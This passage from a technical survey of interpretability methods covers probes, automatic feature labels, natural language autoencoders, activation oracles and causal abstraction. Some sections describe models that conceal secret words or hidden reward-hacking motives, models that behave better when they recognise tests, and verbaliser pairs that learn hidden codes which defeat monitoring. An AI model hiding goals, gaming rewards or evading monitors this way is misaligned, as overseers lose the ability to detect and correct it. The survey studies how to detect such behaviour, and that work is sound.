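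These theorems don't guarantee that a linear probe can follow every rule, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews, the probes' accuracy at predicting sentiment fell to chance. Many of the probes predicted the added word perfectly, and these differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. When the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

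In a subtler version, the prompt describes Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, but it doesn't include her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies, while still classifying texts on other topics well. Simpler methods that look for the largest difference between the activations mostly gave the right answer in this case but failed with the added words and with Alice's stated opinion.

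"Alice's opinion" is also only one possible label for what the probe detects. In the experiment with the stated opinion, each text contains Alice's verdict and ends with "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may just detect whether the verdict and the final word are the same. To distinguish these labels, a researcher could reword Alice's verdict, for example as "Alice loved it".

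One reply is that the conditions were meant only to narrow the search. Burns has suggested that a model contains few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because tracking what many groups believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Stricter logical tests would rule out "Shed", but they are less help in ruling out the opinions of a consistent believer. The test with "and" has the same weakness, since those opinions also obey the rules for "and".

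The effect was weaker in a version of the T5 model with extra training to follow instructions, where the probes switched to Alice's opinion only after the prompt had repeated it several times. Probes trained on correct answers continued to work well in all the experiments, so the sentiment could still be read from the model, but the unsupervised methods had picked out something more prominent.

A probe trained on correct answers might detect truth or what an educated person would say, because the answers record what people believe. The two labels agree on every question that people answer correctly, and only those questions have reliable answers to train on. Selectivity doesn't distinguish the labels, because what people say is far from random. The shuffling control from 2026 suggests a partial test. If a researcher compares only statements that the same speaker has endorsed, or only statements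 that most people believe, a probe that still separates true from false must be using something other than endorsement or popularity. The test needs statements that most people get wrong but whose truth value the researcher knows, and it doesn't work for questions that nobody can answer yet.

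## Writing descriptions for features

A sparse autoencoder often has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label one by one, so researchers usually ask a language model to describe them. Steven Bills and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2.

### From examples to a score

Researchers run the network on a large body of text and record where a feature is active. They show some of these passages to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description of what the passages have in common. A second model, the scorer, uses only the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages. The score measures how well these predictions match the recorded activations.

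In the original version, the scorer predicts the feature's activation on every word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is expensive, so many researchers now give the scorer an easier task. In detection, the scorer is given a mixture of passages and picks out those that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain words marked and predicts whether those words activate the feature. A description that captures the topic of a passage but not the specific word that activates the feature can do well at detection and badly at fuzzing.

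*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied both tasks to a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, it used 20 passages, five from each quarter of the feature's range of activation strengths, and compared one description each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Llama also scored all the descriptions, including its own, but a classification task leaves less room for bias towards its own descriptions than rating their quality would.

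### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose a feature is active in 20 of 1,000 passages, and these are exactly the passages about string instruments. Eight of the 20 are about violins. Altogether, 100 of the 1,000 passages are about music.

If we treat a label as a prediction of when the feature is active, its precision is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature. Its recall is the share of activating passages that fit the label. Intersection over union combines the two by dividing the number of passages that both fit the label and activate the feature by the number that do either or both.

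| Label | Passages that fit | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 100 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.920 |
| String instruments | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Violins | 8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.988 |
| A label that fits nothing | 0 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.980 |

Neither recall nor precision is enough alone, because "music" has the same recall as the correct label and "violins" has the same precision. Accuracy is a poor guide because the feature is rare. An empty label is right 98 per cent of the time, more often than "music".

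Suppose the eight violin passages activate the feature most strongly. If the explainer is given only those eight, it has no evidence for choosing among the three labels, because all three fit every passage. A score that uses only the strongest examples measures recall on them, so it is also perfect for all three labels.

Bills and colleagues added randomly chosen passages to those that activate a feature most strongly, but the combined sample can still greatly overstate a description's precision. Eight random passages will usually include at most one that is about music and doesn't activate the feature. The description "music" would then have a precision of about 0.89 or higher on the combined sample of 16, even though its precision over all 1,000 passages is 0.2.

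Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether scores detect these two kinds of error. They started with a label that describes a neuron well and a record of which inputs fit it. In the missing-labels test, they removed about half of the fitting inputs at random, which makes the label too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added random inputs until about twice as many were recorded as fitting, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. They tried 18 scores on neurons and probes from image and language models, and a score passed if it fell in more than 90 per cent of cases in every version of the tests. The table shows the results on real networks for six of the scores.

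| Score | Fell when the label became too narrow (%) | Fell when the label became too broad (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 |
| Intersection over union | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 |

Only five scores passed, including correlation and intersection over union. Correlation failed when Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it from 25 of the strongest inputs and 25 random ones, a sampling method that many researchers have used. Most of the failures came from rare features, which is a problem for sparse autoencoders because they are trained to make features rare. When a neuron was active on more than a tenth of the inputs, every score except recall could detect a label that was too broad.

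Some researchers instead generate new inputs from the label and check whether those inputs activate the feature. This has the opposite bias, because it doesn't reveal what else activates the feature. Testing the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts only on pictures of cats would make "cat faces" look like a complete description.

Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as a minimum requirement. Even a score that passes them can compare labels only on the inputs in the dataset. If a dataset contains no plurals like "children" and no singular nouns like "lens", the labels "plural subject" and "noun ending in s" fit exactly the same passages, so every score ranks them equally.

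### Labels that depend on the text

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed that a single BERT neuron can seem to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex, and that the same is true of directions that combine several neurons. The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. A label could therefore be a fair summary of the examples it was based on and still fail on another dataset.

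More varied English text would help with this problem, but it wouldn't show whether a label holds in other languages. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert text between the two without loss, so the script can change while the language, wording and meaning stay the same.

Karne studied features of Gemma 3 27B using 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. A feature qualified if it was active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and if its automatic label described content rather than spelling or language. Karne then counted how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

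| Layer | English paraphrase (% missed) | Original Russian (% missed) | Serbian, Latin (% missed) | Serbian, Cyrillic (% missed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

In layer 40, for example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Karne suggests that features are least reliable on the kinds of text that were rarest in training. The order of the results fits this explanation, although the study didn't measure the training text directly.

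The method of choosing features favours English and Russian, so Karne treats the gaps between languages as upper limits. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets avoids this problem. If anything, choosing features that respond to Russian, which also uses Cyrillic, should have helped the Cyrillic version. The study is also limited because it follows one feature at a time, and a more general feature may carry the same information when the athletes feature is inactive.

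We could describe the athletes feature as a detector that sometimes fails, or relabel it "Olympic athletes, except in Serbian Cyrillic". We face the same choice with "sameness, except for this pair" in the matching task. Either way, anyone using such a feature to monitor a model needs to know where it stops working, and the original label doesn't include that information.

### One description for many features

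A label can predict a feature's activations well and still fail to identify the feature, because the label may fit other features too. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, studied 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand using only 235 different descriptions. About 82 per cent of the features shared a description with at least one other, and 101 had the description "plural nouns".

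Identifying one of 722 equally likely features takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits. On average, the description supplied 6.65 bits and left 2.85, about as much uncertainty as choosing among seven features.

Detection doesn't reveal this problem, because two features that are active on the same test passages and have the same description get the same score. McCann proposes a further test, called discrimination scoring, that compares a feature with its neighbours, the features most similar to it. For each neighbour, a researcher finds passages that activate only the original feature and passages that activate only the neighbour. A language model then uses the original feature's description to predict which passages are more likely to activate it. If "plural nouns" fits both kinds of passage equally well, the score is about 0.5, the level expected by chance. With eight neighbours and four pairs of passages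 for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. McCann hasn't yet tried it on a large set of automatic labels.

The 82 per cent figure probably doesn't apply to dictionaries in general. Many of the labels, such as "plural animate nouns" and "promotes singular verbs", concern grammatical number, so the experts were describing an unusually similar group of features. Some repetition is also harmless, because a network may carry the same information through several layers. Two features in different layers can share a label as long as the researcher records where each one is.

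McCann's evidence is more troubling where the experts left a difference they knew about out of the label. They labelled some features "plural nouns" but recorded in separate notes that some of these were active in algebra and others in scientific writing. Longer labels would have preserved this information. McCann expects automatic labels to be at least as repetitive as human ones, but the study didn't test them.

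Kim and colleagues asked three researchers with experience in interpretability to compare pairs of similar features. In one pair, the first feature was active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while the second was active only on "state". The description "references to 'state'" was accurate for the second feature, but the comparison showed that the first seemed to respond to every word beginning with "sta" except "state". The researcher who examined the pair concluded that the two features divided these words arbitrarily, a fault that is easy to miss when looking at either feature alone.

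The researchers also judged whether descriptions fitted individual features. For comparison, Kim and colleagues sorted the same features using fixed rules based on scores and other automatic measurements. The rules identified only 10 per cent of the features whose activating passages had no common pattern, and classed 58 per cent of these features as well explained. The researchers identified between 67 and 87 per cent of them.

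These figures come from 233 features that one member of the team had classified with help from a language model, so they measure agreement with that person rather than with known correct answers. Across all five categories, each researcher's results were only slightly better than the rules', scoring 0.37 to 0.41 compared with 0.36, where 1 is perfect. The difference was small mainly because each researcher made only 138 to 168 judgements, which software then extended to thousands of features the researcher hadn't examined. The judgements made by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65.

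Descriptions can also influence the people checking them. One researcher read the descriptions before the passages and later changed three verdicts from "needs revision" to "well explained". One of these descriptions was "missing", which the researcher eventually matched to phrases such as "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues attribute these changes to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first idea one encounters. They recommend looking for a pattern before reading the description.

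### Describing a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked how well descriptions score when a network has had no training. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some copies, they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the trained and randomized networks, had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

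In many settings, the random networks' features scored about as well as the trained networks'. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word received a new random vector. In the other random networks, a word starts with the same vector each time it appears, so a feature can respond consistently to that word even though the network has learned nothing.

The descriptions may well be correct. If a feature in a random network responds to the word "dog", then "the word 'dog'" describes it accurately. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as expected if they tracked more abstract properties. The fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference.

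Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In one, automatic scores distinguished trained from random single-layer networks. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap for their smallest models. In another earlier study, sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be a special case because many individual words are both rare and meaningful, while useful concepts in chess need not be rare.

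Heap and colleagues allow that sparse autoencoders may find learned features in trained models, but their results show that a high average score isn't evidence of this by itself, since simple word detectors can also produce one. Scores from a random network provide a baseline for comparison.

### Labels based on effects

All these scores test what activates a feature. Its effects may be different, as with the feature for business competition that promoted words about war. To describe the effects, a researcher can list the vocabulary items that the feature's direction favours, or amplify the feature and describe how the model's text changes.

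The two kinds of label support different uses. A company that wants to find conversations about weapons needs a label that predicts when the feature is active, and a high detection score supports that use. If the company wants to stop a model from discussing weapons, it needs to know what happens when it suppresses the feature, which a detection score doesn't measure.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to label features without using passages that activate them. They added a feature's direction to a language model's activations while the model processed a fixed prompt asking for an explanation, and trained the later layers so that the model would output a description of the feature. After training, the model could describe features that weren't in its training data from their directions alone.

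Another language model judged whether these descriptions agreed with existing labels. It found agreement for 52.3 per cent of 1,000 test features in layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, 26.7 per cent in layer 53, and 5.5 per cent in layer 22 of the much smaller Gemma 3 1B. Meng and colleagues included only features whose existing labels had passed a quality check, so agreement might be lower across a whole dictionary.

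Meng and colleagues trained the model on labels that came from activating passages, so it learned to guess what activates a feature from the feature's direction, not to describe the feature's effects. This agreement therefore doesn't confirm the labels from the output side, but it does show that the direction contains enough information to recover many of them. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because either label could be wrong, or one could fit the feature's inputs and the other its effects. The decline in later layers may mean that features there are more closely tied to outputs, but the model also has less computation left at those layers to process the added direction.

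### Deception and test awareness

Labels matter most when people rely on them to detect dangerous behaviour. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined features of Gemma on examples from a game in which language models lied. Features with the automatic labels "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive on most examples. Only one feature, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

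The features may be inactive because they respond to text about deception, such as a news report on a fraud, rather than to deceptive statements. The labels would then be accurate for the passages they were based on but misleading for anyone using the features to detect lies. Testing this would require both honest passages about lying and lies that never mention deception.

Researchers have tested a rival label for test awareness, a model's recognition that someone is evaluating it. They often train a probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chats, but benchmark questions often have a distinctive layout, so the probe might detect only the layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) distinguishes the two possibilities by using all four combinations of format and context.

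| Prompt | Prediction if the label is "test awareness" | Prediction if the label is "benchmark format" |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | high | high |
| Evaluation, chat format | high | low |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | low | high |
| Ordinary use, chat format | low | low |

The usual training data contain only the combinations in the top and bottom rows, where both labels make the same predictions. When the study added the other two, probes trained in the usual way mainly tracked format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that training on pairs that separate format from context did recover a genuine signal of context. "Benchmark format" is therefore the better label for the usual probe's direction, but the model also carries some information about whether a prompt is an evaluation. The experiment used linear probes on only Llama 3.1 8B, so other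 models might differ.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) controls for format in another way. It derives a direction from 16 pairs of prompts matched in task, style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents the task as ordinary use and the other presents it as an evaluation, for example by explicitly mentioning a benchmark or test. This matching makes "benchmark format" a much less likely label for the direction, but "the prompt mentions a test" is still possible. A teacher's request for help writing an exam could distinguish that label from "the model is being evaluated", because it mentions a test without testing the model.

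Researchers can also test the label by checking how the feature affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that inhibited the model's representations of evaluation awareness. Tim Hua, who has worked on similar experiments, writes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that Anthropic used both features related to evaluations and directions from contrasting prompts, such as ones that called a scenario real or fictional. Suppressing these representations reduced how often the model mentioned being tested and sometimes made misaligned responses more common. We would expect this if the model had behaved better because it recognised the tests.

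A commenter on Hua's post doubts that a model is less aware of being tested just because it mentions the test less often. The intervention might make the model less willing to say controversial things, or less aware of what influences its decisions, so that it stops mentioning the test while still recognising it. Hua replies that the effects on spoken and unspoken awareness are probably closely related, especially when the direction comes from contrasting prompts rather than from examples of the model talking about tests.

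In a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, the same kind of intervention again reduced remarks about being tested but hardly changed the rate of misaligned responses. Hua tentatively suggests that Opus relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. If the commenter's concern is right, the intervention may instead have mainly suppressed the remarks rather than the model's awareness. A researcher could look for a measure of awareness that doesn't depend on what the model says about it. For example, if a model behaves differently on matched prompts with and without signs of a test, an intervention that removes its awareness should close that gap, while one that only suppresses its remarks should not.

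## Translating activations into sentences

A verbaliser is a language model trained to describe a whole activation in sentences, so it writes a new description for each word of each input. The earlier descriptions each covered a single feature and stayed the same wherever that feature was active. With a verbaliser, a researcher can read about an activation without first choosing which features to examine.

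### A round trip through English

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the natural language autoencoder, a method they developed at Anthropic, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but represents an activation as English text instead of a list of coefficients. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation h inserted where a word would normally go, and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens (words or parts of words). The reconstructor reads only this text and produces AR(z), an estimate of the activation. The training objective is to minimise the average squared distance ‖h − AR(z)‖².

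The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes the texts that led to better reconstructions more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

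In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbaliser's text for the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, the word the model later used to end the couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

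An activation oracle also turns activations into text, but it answers a specific question, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on questions with known answers. For example, they might instruct a model to bring up quantum mechanics, then ask the oracle what the model is about to discuss. This training checks the oracle's answers against facts, but only for questions that someone can already answer. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need known answers for training, so it can report things nobody thought to ask about, but its reconstruction error doesn't measure whether those reports are true.

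### Exchanging the words

Suppose an activation is a single number, 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and the verbaliser can write only "plural" or "singular". One verbaliser and reconstructor use the words normally, while another pair swaps their meanings.

| Subject | h | Normal text | Reconstruction | Coded text | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the keys | 1 | plural | 1 | singular | 1 |
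| the key | −1 | singular | −1 | plural | −1 |

Both pairs have an error of 0, so the code is visible only if a reader outside the pair sees the text. Given the coded text for "the keys", the normal reconstructor turns "singular" into −1, and the squared error is (1 − (−1))² = 4.

The same is true of longer texts. Let c be any rule that exchanges texts one for one. If the verbaliser outputs c(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor applies c⁻¹ first, the result is AR(c⁻¹(c(z))) = AR(z), so the error for each activation is unchanged. This is the same as the value swap, except that two networks could learn it together during training.

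### What keeps the text readable

Reconstructions can improve even as the text becomes garbled, which happened in some early runs when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started training from plain copies of the model. They now begin with a supervised stage. Another Claude model reads a passage and summarises what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activation from the summary. After this stage alone, the reconstructions explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

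In the two-word example, the supervised stage would train the reconstructor to map "plural" to 1. If the verbaliser then began to write "singular" for 1, the error would rise from 0 to 4, so training would discourage this first step towards the code.

Training also penalises the verbaliser for departing from how it wrote after the supervised stage. If the verbaliser always writes the same word for a given activation, the penalty is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that it wrote that word at the end of the supervised stage. For example, if it wrote "plural" for an activation of 1 with a probability of 90 per cent and "singular" with a probability of 10 per cent, the penalty is about 0.11 for always writing "plural" and about 2.30 for always writing "singular".

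The penalty gives much less protection against false details. Suppose a passage is about a Korean dynasty, and the verbaliser originally named either of two kings with equal probability. Always naming the wrong king incurs a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69, the same as always naming the right one. The pair could therefore use the king's name to carry information about something else, and the text would still look normal.

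Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting the texts before reconstruction. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly, so little of the information depends on exact wording. But this test could miss the code in the two-word example, because a reconstructor that maps "singular" to 1 might also map "only one" or the French *singulier* to 1. Most claims in the texts are at least related to the passage the model was reading, which is better evidence against a wholesale exchange. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think that enough further training would probably produce a code.

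*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports such codes in small networks. The inputs were stories and marketplace descriptions made by filling slots in a template, so the correct description of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the pair developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. One code used a slot that came after the activation's position in the input, so the text couldn't have been describing anything the network had processed by then.

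Dingeto then gave the texts to a reconstructor trained separately from the verbaliser. Between 53 and 89 per cent of claims in the coded slots affected the reconstruction with the original reconstructor, but only 8 to 23 per cent did with the separate one, while true claims kept their effect. These networks were far simpler than Claude and had much less ordinary English to constrain them, but testing with a separately trained reconstructor would work for large models too.

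### Identifying a state without describing it

Even a text in plain English with no hidden code can be wrong about what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of a text that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state, and the second characterises it by describing what it does. These claims roughly correspond to the input and output sides of a label.

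The reconstructor may need only the identifying part, in which case deleting the rest doesn't change the score. Replacing the rest with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only if the new words change the reconstructed activation. Šekrst and Geld also compare "the state where Dallas is" with "the Lone Star State". Both phrases refer to Texas, but only the first helps explain how a model gets from Dallas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If both phrases led to the same reconstruction, they would get the same score.

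Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already reported some evidence that the reconstructor responds to truth. They deleted individual claims about the input and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. It worsened most when they deleted true claims, less for false claims on a related subject, and least for unrelated false claims, although the pattern was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same order would appear if the reconstructor responded only to how close a claim was to the subject. They add that the deleted claims were all about the input, so the test didn't cover what the activation does. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, when it should have fallen if the score reliably penalized them.

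The developers' best evidence comes from changing what the model does. In one experiment, the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and added the resulting difference to the activation at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. In the couplet, adding "mouse" to the text might simply have made that word more likely, but here the edit didn't mention odd numbers. (The behaviour is fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.)

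Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the choice. They doubt that this makes the state a belief about rewards, because a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs might respond in the same way. They also point out that the evidence came from the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score.

They are right about the score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who treat the texts as sources of hypotheses and check them by other means, don't claim otherwise. The harder problem, as Šekrst and Geld argue, is that such checks are least available for hidden goals and strategic deception, where developers most want the tool. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the characterising part of a text and reconstructing the activation again. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the researcher should mark that part as unverified. If it does, the researcher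 can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as expected from the text.

### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto tested claims in texts from a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. In each test, Dingeto replaced one claim with a false alternative, such as a different name or date, and left the rest of the text unchanged. If the reconstruction got worse by more than a set amount, Dingeto counted the claim as grounded.

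Reconstructions from the whole texts were good, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. In a separate check, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the true figure would still be about 7 per cent.

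Paraphrasing the texts did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding the content words ruined it. The score therefore seems to depend on the general subject, which many different details would convey equally well. Linear probes on the activation were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general meaning, so the verbaliser often had little to base a name or date on. Rewarding it for grounded claims didn't help, because it learned to combine sentences in ways that improved the reward without grounding more of its claims.

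Dingeto's solution, called RECAP, is to train the model under study to keep certain facts readable. It adds linear predictors of those facts to one of the model's layers during training. Training minimises L + wP, where L is the model's usual error at predicting text, P is the predictors' error on the chosen facts and w is the weight given to P. In the small networks, new verbalisers stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared.

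The results were weaker on Pythia 160M, where verbalisers stated the chosen content correctly only 44 to 46 per cent of the time, although the figure was close to zero without RECAP. New linear probes did much better, so a researcher could use them to check the text. When an adversary rewrote texts to contain false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still separated true claims from false ones with a score of 0.95, compared with 0.51 without RECAP (0.5 is chance).

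This lets us test a verbaliser's claims, but only those about facts the developer chose in advance. It also changes the network's weights, so we can't use it to find out what an existing model's activations mean.

### Guessing from the question or from memory

A verbaliser is a language model with its own knowledge, so it can write something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. An activation oracle can also draw on the question it is asked. If a researcher asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may say yes because the question suggests it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by about 10 per cent. When asked about a model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

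Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, point out that a wrong answer from an oracle is hard to diagnose because the oracle reads the activation and answers the question in a single step. They instead first try to reconstruct the original text from the activation, without using the question. A separate model then answers questions using only the reconstructed text, which a researcher can inspect.

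On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, an activation oracle scored 0.380 for general meaning and 0.465 for details, out of 1. The best version of the two-step method scored 0.625 and 0.623. The same language model judged the answers and supplied the training rewards, which may have inflated the improvement. More than a third of the reconstructed texts were highly repetitive. In a separate test on clinical summaries, with a different judge, the method produced false patient names far less often than methods trained to answer questions.

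In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic on activations to test whether verbalisers respond to what is in an activation. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman", which should point to "queen". Across four models and thousands of analogies, 80 to 87 per cent of the texts named the expected word, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. Because a verbaliser might produce "queen" by associating it with "woman", they also ran the analysis on only those analogies where the added word by itself never led to the answer. The texts still named the expected word 77 to 82 per cent of the time.

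### Recovering what a model conceals

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also studied models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt, subtracted one activation from the other and gave the difference to the original model's verbaliser. It produced the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. The verbaliser couldn't have got the word from the user's question or the model's answer, because the most informative activations came before the user's prompt. It couldn't have got the word from the fine-tuning either, because the original model never had that training. This is strong evidence that the word came from the activations.

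The method did less well on models that misbehaved more widely after fine-tuning on harmful material, such as bad medical advice. It detected the problem better than a method that used only the models' outputs, but not as well as the best existing methods.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a harder case, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. The training included documents about a fictional Oxford study of these flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. An AI agent with access to the verbaliser could identify the hidden motive without seeing the training data. Agents with sparse autoencoders found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the motive behind them.

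The verbaliser in this experiment began as a copy of the modified model, so its weights contained information about the fictional study. Its text about "known reward model biases" might have come from those weights as well as from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor, who finds out what the model has learned in either case, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know what one activation means. Verbalisers trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the scoring system, so a concept's absence from the text doesn't show that the model lacks it.

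The texts also sometimes mention being tested when the model's answer doesn't. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the verbaliser's texts indicated awareness of a test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned one. The texts indicated awareness in only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions. In both, the user was designing an evaluation, so the topic of the conversation is a better explanation for the texts than a belief by the model that it was being tested.

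Anthropic has begun to use such tools despite these uncertainties. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that its interpretability team has moved from trying to explain everything a network does to work that can improve safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Turning activations into text has proved more tractable than fully explaining the mechanisms. Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

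## Matching a network to an algorithm by intervention

A probe or a verbaliser can detect something that the network never uses. Causal abstraction is a stricter test, in which the researcher proposes a complete algorithm, states which part of the network holds each of its variables, and checks whether changing that part has the effect the algorithm predicts. This tests a variable's label against both what the variable depends on and what depends on it, because the algorithm specifies both.

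The standard experiment is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and picks one variable of the algorithm. During the base run, they replace the part of the activation that supposedly holds this variable with the same part from the source run, then let the computation continue. They make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's.

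### One swap by hand

The proposed mapping for the hand-built matching network assigns B1 to h1 and h2, B2 to h3 and h4, and C to the output neuron. B1 is 1 when h1 equals h2, B2 is 1 when h3 equals h4, and C is 1 when the output is 0. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

Take (1, 0, 1, 1) as the base and (0, 0, 0, 1) as the source, and swap B2.

| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | p | q | Output |
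|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Base with h3 and h4 from the source | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the circuit, the base gives B1 = 0 and the source gives B2 = 0. These values match, so the third gate should output C = 1. The network's output is 0, which stands for C = 1, so the network and the circuit agree.

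One agreement is weak evidence, because copying h4 alone would have given the same result here. But if the source were (0, 0, 1, 0), copying h4 alone would change nothing, while the circuit would still predict C = 1. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. For this network, we can compute the IIA over all 256 pairs of base and source.

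| Neurons treated as B2 | IIA (%) |
|---|---|
| h3 and h4 | 100 |
| h4 alone | 69 |
| h1 and h2 | 50 |

Copying nothing at all would also score 50 per cent, so a score has to be well above that to count for anything.

The general definition uses two translations. One, τ, converts a state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, converts an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the researcher allows,

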